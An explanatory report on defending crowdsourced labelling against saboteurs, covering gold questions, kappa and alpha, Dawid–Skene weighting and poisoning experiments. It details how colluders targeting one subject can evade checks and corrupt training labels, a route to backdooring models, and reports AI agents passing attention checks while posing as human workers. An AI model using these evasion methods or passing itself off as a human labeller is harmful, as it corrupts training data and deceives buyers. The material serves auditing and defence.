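Giving each worker more questions with known answers improves the estimate of that worker's bias but leaves fewer answers on ordinary items to average. The best number of known-answer questions per worker is about the square root of the total number of items the worker labels. For 400 items, the exact formula gives 19. If the buyer also estimates the biases by comparing workers with one another on ordinary items, even fewer known-answer questions are needed, and on a very large project the best number falls to one per worker.

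These rules are good for honest crowds, but they depend on each worker having the same bias on every item, and the bias of a saboteur with one target varies between items.

### When the errors concern one subject

Take a labeller who sees 19 gold questions, must get 70% right, and answers everything correctly except the 1% of items that concern one subject. All of those they mislabel. If the buyer draws gold questions from the same mix as ordinary work, each has a 99% chance of concerning something else. The chance that none of the 19 touches the subject is

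0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83%.

In the other 17% of cases, the saboteur usually misses just one question and scores 18 out of 19. They would have to miss six to fail, and the chance of that is about one in 40 million. The saboteur also tends to score higher than an honest labeller with 95% accuracy, who misses at least one gold question 62% of the time.

Adding more gold questions of the same kind helps slowly. The labeller has to see 299 of them for a 95% chance that at least one touches the subject. Even then, the auditor has one wrong answer among hundreds of right ones and no evidence that it was deliberate. A gold score estimates average accuracy, which rare, targeted errors barely change.

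### How Scale AI made gold automatically

Writing gold by hand is slow, and questions with a clear answer are hard to find for subjective tasks. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes an automatic method for producing gold that the company built for OpenAI. OpenAI was tuning GPT-2, an early language model, and wanted people to choose the best of several continuations of a text, for instance the most descriptive one. The model generated samples, labellers judged them, the model trained on the judgements, and the cycle repeated over a few days. OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes. That left no time for a second person to check each label, so the quality of the data depended heavily on gold.

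Scale AI's system gave each task in a small subset to several of its most trusted labellers. If nearly all of them chose the same answer, the task became a gold question with that answer. The wider workforce could start only when there were enough gold questions.

The method works well against random mistakes. If five trusted labellers are each wrong 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently, all five are wrong on about three questions in ten million. But if they share a misunderstanding, they agree on the wrong answer, and it becomes gold. Throwing out the disputed questions raises the share of wrong answers. If the trusted labellers agree on the right answer for 600 of 1,000 tasks, disagree on 380 and share the same mistake on 20, the shared mistakes make up 2% of the tasks but 3.2% of the gold. Labellers who know the right answer then lose marks, while those who share the mistake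 gain them. If the system explains its answers, it also teaches the mistake to everyone else. If all 20 mistakes concern one subject, the gold for that subject could be mostly wrong.

Scale AI acknowledged a related weakness, that questions chosen because people agree on the answers no longer represent the whole job. It accepted this because it wanted to remove malicious and unqualified labellers while leaving room for differences of taste. The gap matters more to an auditor, because subjects on which sensible people disagree end up with few gold questions, and a saboteur's answers on those subjects are the easiest to pass off as opinion.

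In one of the project's tasks, labellers chose the most descriptive of four continuations. The right answer to the gold questions was usually the longest, so labellers could pass by picking the longest every time. Scale AI noticed because an audit found a dip in quality and the average time per task was falling. It fixed the problem by adding gold questions whose longest option was wrong.

Two of the company's other improvements helped against careless work but would do little against a saboteur. The system gave labellers more gold questions when their quality appeared to have dropped, and staff audited people whose scores were close to the pass mark. The saboteur in the example above shows no drop in quality and scores well above the pass mark. Auditing a few top scorers at random would address this with little extra work.

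Every day, Scale AI also sent out a sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labelled, and compared the new labels with the researchers'. This is the best protection against an error that trusted labellers share, provided that the sample covers the subject of the error and the researchers don't make the same mistake. Scale AI's 2026 account of its quality checks doesn't mention hidden test questions, although the company may still use them.

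### Better gold and its price

Gold questions also fail if labellers can tell them apart from ordinary work, because the check assumes that labellers behave the same way on both. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can learn to recognise a small set of gold questions that a buyer keeps reusing.

One remedy is to use a larger set of gold questions and keep changing it. Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes software that picks new gold questions from workers' answers and retires those that are old or too subjective. A large set can be expensive. If 10,000 labellers each see 100 gold questions, there are a million showings. Each question in a set of 100 would appear 10,000 times, and limiting each to 50 showings would take 20,000 questions. With five trusted answers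 per question at a dollar each, that larger set would cost $100,000. Rotation by software also needs some human review, because gold questions based on the crowd's own answers can contain the crowd's errors.

Another repair is to make gold items indistinguishable from ordinary ones in every respect, including the computer file. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), the researchers suspected that some workers were not judging the videos at all, and invited 26 of them to a diagnostic test. After the test, they recommended that nothing in a gold file's technical data match the expected answer.

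In a fresh study, new gold questions along these lines rejected 38.8% of submissions. The remaining workers passed a second, hidden set of gold questions 97.5% of the time. With the old gold, workers had rated lightly compressed video 1.9 points worse than the original, on a scale where zero means no difference. With the new gold, the gap was 0.09, which fits the theory that people can't see compression that light. The old gold had let through enough bad ratings to reverse the study's conclusion. The hidden set confirms that the remaining workers were judging the videos, but it can't reveal a weakness that both new sets share.

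Buyers can also choose the gold questions after the work is done, by picking ordinary items at random from the finished labels and having experts answer them. Nobody can recognise these questions in advance, because they haven't been chosen yet. But expert time is expensive, and the results come too late to screen out bad labellers before they start.

None of this makes gold questions more likely to cover a rare subject, so the buyer has to include some on that subject deliberately. Suppose four of the 19 gold questions concern the subject in the example. The labeller gets those four wrong and the other 15 right, scores 79%, and still passes. The buyer therefore has to score each sensitive subject separately. An honest labeller with 90% accuracy on a subject would miss all four questions only once in 10,000, so four misses are a good reason to look more closely.

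Hidden questions aimed at particular subjects can cover only a limited number of them. Four questions on each of 50 subjects would take up half of a labeller's 400 items. The buyer also has to guess which subjects an attacker might choose and define them narrowly enough, because four questions about politics probably won't catch someone who mislabels comments about one politician. Aimed questions are best kept for a short list of subjects on which a wrong answer would do serious harm.

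### Paying for correct gold answers

A buyer can pay a bonus to labellers who pass, as well as dismissing those who fail. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed this with a principal-agent model, economists' standard way to describe an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. The labeller chooses an effort level θ to maximise the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort. The buyer sees only the answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus if they indicate enough effort.

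In the simplest version, each gold answer gets a score that averages θ with a standard deviation of 1, and the labeller earns a bonus W if the mean score reaches a pass mark τ. A little more effort then raises the expected bonus at the rate

W √(n/2π) e^(−n(θ − τ)²/2).

The labeller adds effort until this gain no longer justifies the extra work. At that point, θ exceeds the pass mark by roughly √(ln n / n) when n is large. If the constants cancel, the safety margin is 0.21 with 100 gold questions and 0.03 with 10,000. More gold questions make the test more precise, so the labeller can safely work closer to the pass mark.

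This is why adding gold questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If a labeller's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would shrink exponentially as n grew. When the labeller adapts, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). In the simplest version, it falls from about 1.6% with 100 questions to 0.12% with 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, no pass-or-fail bonus can do better if it gets labellers to make the effort the company wants.

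A company has to set the pass mark just below the quality it wants. If it needs 95% accuracy but pays the full bonus at 70%, it encourages people to aim for a little over 70%. Ipeirotis (2011) criticised thresholds in a talk for the same reason, added that they also get decent, useful workers fired, and proposed paying in proportion to estimated quality. Liu and colleagues find that paying by average gold score brings the company closer to its ideal outcome as n grows, but leaves it less certain about how much effort people will choose to make.

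They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants for research. Each person compared nine pairs of chatbot replies and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold pairs looked ordinary, and their answers had been predicted with near certainty by a reward model, which is software that predicts which reply people will prefer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular reply.

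| Type of gold | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one gold wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking gold questions separated good labellers from poor ones by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the instructed kind. The direction is plausible, but the sample is small. Even if each group of 45 had split evenly and every answer were independent, the standard error on the 4.1-point difference would be about 5 points. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether paying it made anyone more careful.

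A bonus works on careless labellers because they want money and dislike effort, the only two motives included in the model of their behaviour. A saboteur also wants to corrupt the trained model. Suppose the saboteur from the earlier example can earn a $100 bonus. If the pass mark is 70%, mislabelling the chosen subject costs them almost nothing, because the chance of failing is one in 40 million. If the bonus is proportional to the gold score, the sabotage costs them a dollar on average. Requiring 19 right answers out of 19 raises the expected cost to $17, but an honest labeller with 95% accuracy would then lose the bonus 62% of the time. Anyone who values the attack at more than $17 will still go ahead. The bonus does help the auditor, because fewer careless errors make deliberate ones easier to spot.

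### AI agents and attention checks

Attention checks rest on the idea that only a careful reader can pass. AI agents, programs that can read and fill in a web page, now pass almost every time. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an artificial survey respondent that passed 99.8% of checks in 6,000 trials. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with three free models small enough to run on one ordinary machine. In 600 attempts at a test survey, the models passed the attention checks on both question pages every time they finished.

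The same thing happens in labelling as in these surveys. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 people to mark errors in short hotel advertisements. One attention check promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, despite a bonus for doing so, while two AI models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed. Yet neither model was reliable at the real task, since o3-mini missed most of the errors and Gemma 3 marked too few of the claims that nobody could verify from the hotel's description. A buyer who relied on attention checks would have kept both models and dismissed three quarters of the people, though many of those people had also done poor work, often by marking correct text as wrong.

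How often AI agents do paid work unnoticed is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat to surveys. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, cites a study that detected agents in at most 1% of responses on every type of platform except Amazon Mechanical Turk. But real AI agents in that study scored at or above the human average on nearly every quality measure, so the figure may be low partly because good agents are hard to detect.

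More promising checks examine how somebody answers instead of what they answer. Prolific launched one in February 2026 that looks for signs of automated software. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. That is a strong result, but a true false-alarm rate of 2% could still produce no false alarms in 124 tries. The AI surveys came from only five systems, and the lead researcher works for Prolific and is one of Westwood's critics in the paper with Rothschild. A check for automated software can also miss a person who reads an item, asks a chatbot and types in the reply, and it won't catch a saboteur who does all the labelling by hand.

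## Agreement scores and reliability estimates

A buyer who has too few gold questions, which are questions with known answers, can compare labellers with one another instead. If several people label the same item, the buyer can use how often they agree to estimate how reliable each person is, then give the reliable ones more weight in the final label. This method covers every item with more than one label, which is far more of a dataset than gold questions can cover. But labellers who agree on a wrong answer get the same score as labellers who agree on the right one.

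### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 1,000 comments include 10 abusive ones. Two labellers who mark every comment "harmless" without reading agree 100% of the time and miss all the abuse.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

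κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Now suppose labeller A gets all 1,000 comments right, while labeller B marks 5 of the 10 abusive ones "harmless". They agree on 995 comments, or 99.5%. A uses "abusive" for 1% of comments and B for 0.5%, so

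expected agreement = 0.01 × 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.9851,

κ = (0.995 − 0.9851) / (1 − 0.9851) ≈ 0.66.

Raw agreement makes B look almost perfect. Kappa shows that something is wrong, and B has in fact missed half the abuse. The score changes a great deal if A makes five mistakes too:

| Abusive comments marked "harmless" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| B misses 5, A misses none | 99.5% | 0.66 |
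| A and B miss 5 each, none in common | 99% | about 0 |
| A and B miss the same 5 | 100% | 1 |

The last two rows contain the same number of wrong labels. If A and B coordinate, kappa rises from about zero to a perfect score, because it measures agreement beyond chance. Such agreement is a reasonable sign of quality only if the labellers' errors are independent. Labellers who paste items into the same chatbot can get the same high score without colluding.

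Kappa also loses its sensitivity when the target is a small part of a common class. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 comments are abusive, and B mislabels all 5 comments that insult one politician and no others. Raw agreement is again 99.5%, but expected agreement is now 50%, so kappa is a near-perfect 0.99. An auditor can detect this by measuring agreement separately on each sensitive subject, because A and B disagree on all five of those comments.

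Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of labellers. It allows for items that some of them skipped, and on a rating scale it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

For A and B in the first row of the table, alpha is also about 0.66. Klaus Krippendorff usually advises relying on data that score above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.667 and 0.8. A buyer can use these thresholds to find vague instructions or a careless workforce, but a single figure for a large dataset is of very little use for detecting one saboteur. If one of 100 equally busy labellers mislabels 1% of their items, one label in 10,000 is wrong, and raw agreement between pairs of labellers falls by at most 0.02 percentage points.

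Comparing labellers pair by pair would be a better way to find colluders than comparing each labeller with the majority of the others, but it is less practical because two people in a large crowd rarely label the same item. With 1,000 accounts and three randomly chosen labellers per item, any two given accounts would both label about six items in every million.

### Low agreement on Reddit posts

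Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) caught bad work with that comparison in *Brexit Means Brexit*. Eight Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. The researchers defined agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority label, with no correction for chance. After small trials they expected a score of about 0.80, but the first two full batches of 1,000 posts scored 0.746 and 0.710.

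A few very active workers had labelled at random or in a fixed pattern without reading the posts, although everyone on the job had an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. The researchers calculated how often each worker's labels matched the majority label from the other seven people. They removed the labels of anyone who matched less than 25% of the time and had the posts labelled again, after which agreement in the two batches rose to 0.866 and 0.908. From then on they admitted only workers who had given at least 20 labels and matched the majority at least half the time.

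Those figures exclude every post on which fewer than five of the eight labellers agreed. With all posts included, the scores rose less, from 0.671 to 0.757 and from 0.597 to 0.716. Filtering also removed more posts after the clean-up than before. In the worse batch, the share removed rose from 57% to 68%, so the score of 0.908 covers only about a third of the batch.

The check did find workers who were cheating, but how much it would find elsewhere depends on how the labels are distributed. A worker who picks one of three answers at random matches the majority about a third of the time, so the 25% limit mainly catches people who do worse than guessing, and the later 50% requirement catches the guessers. A worker who always answers "neither" would pass both, because that was the final label of 78% of the posts and the worker would match the majority about that often.

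A saboteur could do better still by reading every post carefully and mislabelling only the pro-Brexit ones, which made up 4.5% of the finished dataset. This would lower the saboteur's score by less than five percentage points, and if a few other labellers did the same, they could ruin the smallest class in the dataset.

Discarding disputed posts also lets four hostile labellers out of eight remove a post, even though they can't outvote the other four. An auditor should therefore check whether the discarded posts are concentrated in one subject. Such a concentration could be innocent, because some posts are ambiguous and some questions, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, are partly a matter of taste.

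### Reliability without known answers

A majority vote counts a careless labeller's answer as much as a careful one's, which can lead to the wrong label. Amazon's cloud business gives an example in AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Two workers say that a photograph shows an owl, and a third says it shows a falcon. The first two are usually right 60% of the time and the third 80%. If the bird must be one or the other, and both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an owl is

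(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.36.

The falcon is therefore more likely, at 64%, even though it lost the vote.

In practice, a buyer could calculate each worker's accuracy from the true labels, or the most probable labels from the workers' accuracies, but has neither. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate both together in 1979. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) sets out the two-class version, which the following steps apply to abusive comments.

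Let π be the share of comments that are truly abusive. For labeller j, let αⱼ be the probability of marking an abusive comment "abusive", and βⱼ the probability of marking a harmless one "harmless". These are the two diagonal entries of the labeller's confusion matrix. If comment i is abusive, the probability of the labels it received is

Aᵢ = Π αⱼ (over those who marked it "abusive") × Π (1 − αⱼ) (over those who marked it "harmless"),

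where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. If the comment is harmless, the probability is

Bᵢ = Π (1 − βⱼ) (over those who marked it "abusive") × Π βⱼ (over those who marked it "harmless").

Multiplying the terms is correct only if the labellers' errors are independent. If one labeller copies another, the copied label adds no information, but the formula counts it as independent evidence.

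Nobody knows which comments are abusive, so the likelihood of the whole dataset allows for both possibilities at each comment:

L = Π [π Aᵢ + (1 − π) Bᵢ], multiplied over all comments.

The standard method for finding the values of π, αⱼ and βⱼ that maximise L is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, the software holds the accuracies fixed and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each comment is abusive:

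ωᵢ = π Aᵢ / (π Aᵢ + (1 − π) Bᵢ).

In the maximisation step, it holds those probabilities fixed and recalculates everything else. The new π is the average of all the ωᵢ. With xᵢⱼ equal to 1 if labeller j marked comment i "abusive" and 0 otherwise, the new accuracies are

αⱼ = Σ ωᵢ xᵢⱼ / Σ ωᵢ,

βⱼ = Σ (1 − ωᵢ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) / Σ (1 − ωᵢ),

summed over the comments that labeller j saw. Suppose a labeller saw four comments whose current probabilities of being abusive are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and marked all but the third "abusive". Then αⱼ = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 2.6 ≈ 0.77. The labeller gets most of the credit for the first two comments and only a little for the fourth, which is probably harmless.

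The software repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. No round lowers L. The software then labels every comment with ωᵢ above 0.5 as "abusive".

This procedure uses no known answers, and L stays the same if every label is swapped and every labeller's accuracy is reversed to match. The data are therefore equally consistent with a crowd that is mostly right and a corresponding crowd that is mostly wrong. Software usually resolves this ambiguity by starting from the majority vote, so a labeller's estimated reliability measures agreement with a consensus that the labellers themselves produced.

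### The weight of each vote

The formula becomes simpler if each labeller has the same accuracy pⱼ on both kinds of comment and half of the comments are abusive. Dividing Aᵢ by Bᵢ and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote:

ln(ωᵢ / (1 − ωᵢ)) = total weight for "abusive" − total weight for "harmless",

where each labeller's weight is

wⱼ = ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)).

| Estimated accuracy | Weight |
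|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 98% | 3.89 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |

A worker who guesses has no influence, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the method reverses their answers. In the owl example, the two weaker workers have a combined weight of 0.81, against 1.39 for the third. Majority vote is the special case in which all workers have the same weight. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that several other popular methods also have this form and differ only in how they set the weights.

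A labeller's weight grows faster and faster as their estimated accuracy approaches 100%. A labeller at 98% has almost three times the weight of one at 80%. This weighting is right if the estimates are correct for every item, but it also makes a good reputation very useful to a saboteur.

In honest crowds, the weighted method beats majority vote on some datasets and roughly matches it on others. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) compared the two on four existing datasets. With five labels per item, the weighted method raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 89.4% to 92.9% on putting events in order. On the other two datasets, where majority vote already reached 93% or more, the methods were within half a percentage point of each other. With only two labels per item,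 the weighted method did slightly worse than majority vote on the sentence task, probably because there was too little overlap between labellers to learn from.

### Amazon's version

Amazon sells this kind of aggregation in its labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth. According to AWS's *Enhanced data labeling*, the service uses a variant of expectation-maximisation to combine labels for text and images. By default, three workers label each item in a classification job, and five draw each box around an object in an image. An engineer writing on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, said the exact algorithm is proprietary and recommended at least three labellers.

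Amazon tested its algorithm on 302 photographs of birds, with no hostile workers. With five workers per photograph, the algorithm labelled 273 correctly and majority vote labelled 272. Amazon explains that the two perform similarly when the task is fairly easy or the workers differ little in skill, and that its algorithm had a bigger advantage with fewer workers per photograph.

Ground Truth can also train a model on the workers' labels and use it to label the remaining items if the model's expected agreement with human labels is at least 95%. It checks this agreement on items that people on the same job have labelled. If colluders have already changed the combined labels on one subject, the model learns the false labels, and the check doesn't expose them because its items contain the same errors. A small number of poisoned labels can therefore cause false labels on items that no hostile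 labeller saw.

SageMaker Ground Truth closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, although existing customers can continue to use it. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied its public workforce, closed on 30 September. AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026) reported that the closure also applied to Mechanical Turk workers within Ground Truth, so existing customers must now use their own staff or a vendor's. The Dawid–Skene method is public, so other buyers can still run it on their own labels.

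### How trusted colluders win

Suppose five people label each of 10,000 comments as abusive or harmless. Three are honest and 80% accurate, with independent errors. The other two collude to mislabel 200 comments about one politician and label the rest correctly.

The software starts from the majority vote. On ordinary comments the colluders are always right, so the majority is wrong only if all three honest labellers are, which happens 0.8% of the time. Measured against the majority vote, the colluders look about 98% accurate and the honest labellers about 80%.

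Now take a comment about the politician that all three honest labellers have marked correctly. The weights are

honest labellers: 3 × ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 4.2,

colluders: 2 × ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 7.8.

A majority vote would choose the true label by three votes to two, but the weighted method chooses the false one and gives it a probability of about 97%. In the next maximisation step, the software counts the colluders' false labels as correct and the honest labellers' true ones as mistakes. This raises the colluders' estimated accuracy towards 100% and lowers the honest labellers' to 79%, so the colluders' votes carry even more weight in the next round.

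Majority vote does only moderately well on the politician, because it gives the right label only when all three honest labellers do:

| Share of comments labelled correctly | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 99.2% | 100% |
| Comments about the politician | 51.2% | 0% |
| All comments | 98.2% | 98.0% |

The harm is clearly not in proportion to the errors, because the overall error rate has fallen by four fifths while the labels for one subject have become completely wrong. In the bottom row alone, the methods look similar and the colluders even seem to help, since the three honest labellers on their own would reach just 89.6% by majority vote.

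The method assumes that errors are independent and that a labeller is equally accurate on every comment with the same true label. Both assumptions fail here. If the method treated the colluders as a single source, their combined weight would be 3.9, and three unanimous honest labellers would narrowly outweigh them. The second assumption is close to the one behind gold questions, that people behave the same whether or not anyone is checking. Here the ordinary comments serve as the test, and the colluders label them accurately.

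With three labellers per item, one saboteur may be enough to decide the label. A labeller with an estimated accuracy of 98% has a weight of 3.9, while two honest labellers at 80% have a combined weight of 2.8. Anyone with an estimated accuracy above about 94% can overrule those two. The risk is lower when the honest labellers are more accurate. In the example with five people, if the colluders' estimated accuracy stays at 98%, the three honest labellers win whenever they are unanimous and each has an accuracy above about 93%.

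As a simple check, a buyer who keeps the individual labels can run both methods and list the items where their answers differ. In the example, the list contains about 180 of the 10,000 comments. Around 100 are about the politician, and the other 80 are comments that all three honest labellers happened to get wrong. An expert reading the list would repeatedly find false labels on one subject, whereas 180 comments picked at random would include only about four on that subject. Real lists would be longer, because honest people tend to make mistakes on the same hard items. The check also fails where hostile accounts are in the majority, since both methods then produce the false label. Some newer ways of combining answers have mathematical guarantees against a limited number of hostile labellers.

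### What poisoning experiments measured

Researchers have tested these methods by adding simulated hostile labellers to existing datasets. Most tests measure damage to the combined labels rather than to a model trained on them. Many also give the attacker access to honest labellers' answers, which a platform can usually keep hidden, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a platform is likely to see.

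Miao and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene method on three yes-or-no tasks. In one dataset, 64 people had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, giving each photograph about eight labels. When 27% of the labellers were hostile, the combined label changed on nearly half of the photographs. Two hostile labellers with 250 labels each changed the combined label on more than 10%.

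In the second result, the two labellers supplied under 3% of all the labels, but their combined 500 labels changed the outcome for more than 200 photographs. This is possible only where the honest votes were already nearly tied. On a set of 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, the damage stayed at about 2% or less. Extra labels on closely divided items should therefore be a good use of money, if the people who give them are chosen at random.

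Hostile labellers who contradicted everyone else got low weights in these tests and did little damage. The successful ones agreed with the crowd on many items, and when they made up 5% of the workforce, their estimated reliability was high compared with the honest labellers'. They broke both assumptions that fail in the politician example.

Miao and colleagues count every changed label as damage, even if the original was wrong. In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) object that an attack can correct a mistake by accident, and they compare the results with the true answers instead. They tested eight ways of combining labels on the same tweets and on 8,315 pairs of product descriptions, each labelled three times for whether both descriptions referred to the same thing.

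When hostile labellers gave the wrong answer to everything, Dawid–Skene was one of the two most resistant methods, because it identified them and gave their labels less weight. Methods that estimate reliability generally held up while there were few attackers, but they got almost no answers right once the share of hostile labellers passed 40% to 50%. At that point the attackers' wrong answers form the consensus, so the methods rate the attackers as reliable and the honest labellers as unreliable.

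The ranking changed when the hostile labellers lied only about chosen items, a fifth of the product pairs or a tenth of the tweets. Dawid–Skene's overall accuracy stayed high, but its accuracy on the chosen items was among the worst of the eight methods. Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, because most of their answers were true. When the attackers lied about a much larger share of the items, Dawid–Skene detected them better. Its weakness against narrow attacks is a problem for auditors, because somebody planting a backdoor would want a narrow attack.

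In a comparison by Tahmasebian and colleagues, the most resistant method overall was a neural network that learns to combine labels without explicitly scoring each labeller's reliability. A modified majority vote, which penalises labellers according to how they answer disputed items, also did well against narrow attacks that needed no inside knowledge. When attackers had full knowledge of the method and everyone's answers, every method's accuracy dropped quickly. More labels per item generally helped.

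Chen and colleagues tested hostile labellers who no longer knew which method the buyer used but could now choose which items to label. The researchers added five of these labellers to each of four datasets and tested eight methods on the results. They measured the attack's success as the share of correctly labelled items whose labels became wrong.

Each hostile labeller handled half of the dataset, far more than a typical honest one. The number of hostile people therefore gives a poor idea of the size of the attack, and it is more useful to compare the damage with their share of all the labels:

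| Task | Honest labels per item | Hostile share of labellers | Hostile share of labels | Correct results that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting events in order | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Opinion of a company | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Whether two products are the same | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The attackers didn't know the buyer's method, so they prepared for a substitute, either Dawid–Skene or ZenCrowd, a simplified version of Dawid–Skene. The last column averages their results over all eight methods. In the product task, five of the 181 people supplied nearly half of the labels, which makes it less surprising that they changed more than half of the correct results. Limiting how much one account can label and assigning the work randomly would have prevented much of this.

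Ueda and colleagues suggest another remedy, giving less weight to labels from people who answer very many items. They report that this made aggregation more robust to colluders. In two of their four datasets, the busiest labellers tended to be less accurate. But the correction is harmful when the busiest labellers are the most accurate, and a buyer usually can't tell whether they are without some items with known answers.

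In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave the hostile labellers ten gold questions. Honest labellers averaged 84% on both language tasks, while the hostile ones averaged about 75%. The hostile labellers outscored the honest ones on the other two tasks, by 87% to 80% for opinions and 91% to 79% for products. On average, all of these groups would have passed at a typical mark of 70%. The gold questions were chosen at random, so they measured average accuracy and did not reveal the pattern in the errors.

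Ratings on a scale have the same problem. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied methods that combine numerical ratings and give more weight to people who are usually close to the consensus. In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers made 10% of the labellers hostile and targeted 60 texts. The average squared error on those texts was 93.69, so a typical combined rating moved by a little under 10 points, or about 5% of the scale, with only one hostile rating per text.

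Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The milder one sorts the ratings for each item, splits them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. Extreme ratings fall into the outer groups, so they affect the result less. This method adds little for yes-or-no labels, because the median of a set of yes-or-no votes is the majority vote.

The other defence leaves out each labeller in turn, measures how far the combined ratings move, then removes the most influential labellers. It reduced the error more, but the buyer has to supply the number of hostile labellers. If the buyer guesses ten and there are none, it removes ten honest labellers, who may well be the careful ones who disagreed with a mistaken crowd.

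Both defences reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. With 30% of the sources hostile in a set of temperature forecasts, the median method still had a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to an error of nearly 4 degrees. The attackers in these tests had prepared for the original methods, not the defences. An attacker who knew about a defence could plan around it, so it may protect less well in practice than it did in the tests.

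## Combining answers when some labellers are hostile

Suppose six people label the same comments as abusive or harmless. Three of them answer correctly. The other three have agreed in advance to mislabel every comment about one politician and label the rest correctly. The buyer sees two groups of three who agree on most comments but disagree on every comment about that politician.

Now swap the roles, so that the second group is honest and the first group colluded. The buyer's file contains exactly the same labels. In symbols,

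Pr(labels | first group honest) = Pr(labels | second group honest),

so the labels give no reason to prefer either group. Any software that gets the politician right in one case gets him wrong in the other, and more comments would only repeat the split.

The buyer needs information from somewhere else. It could assume that most labellers are honest, but that doesn't break a tie of three against three. A few trusted answers would break it. If the groups differ on 200 of 10,000 comments, an expert who labels comments at random must label 149 to have a 95% chance of including one of the 200. An expert who labels only comments on which the groups differ could break the tie with one. Even an expert who is right 90% of the time could label five such comments, go with the majority, and pick the wrong group less than 1% of the time.

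Keeping colluders from communicating can also help, depending on the task. If there are ten possible labels and three saboteurs each choose a wrong one at random, all three will choose the same one only one time in 81. But a yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer, so saboteurs who target the same item will give the same wrong answer even without communicating.

### Penalties for disagreement

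*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) describes a method that relies on an honest majority and scores labellers on yes-or-no tasks from disagreements alone. On each disputed item, everyone who answered "yes" gets a penalty of 1 divided by the number of "yes" answers, and likewise for "no". If four people say "yes" and one says "no", the four get 0.25 each and the dissenter gets 1. A labeller's score is their average penalty over disputed items. The buyer removes the person with the highest score, recalculates, and after a few rounds combines the remaining labels in the usual way.

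This works against people who give the same answer to everything, if enough of the crowd is honest. Suppose half of the items are truly "yes" and each item has many labels. A perfectly accurate labeller then gets a lower penalty than someone who always answers "yes" only if the honest share of the crowd, q, satisfies

q > 1 / (1 + μ),

where μ is twice the honest labellers' average accuracy, minus 1. If they average 80%, μ is 0.6 and more than 62.5% of the crowd must be honest.

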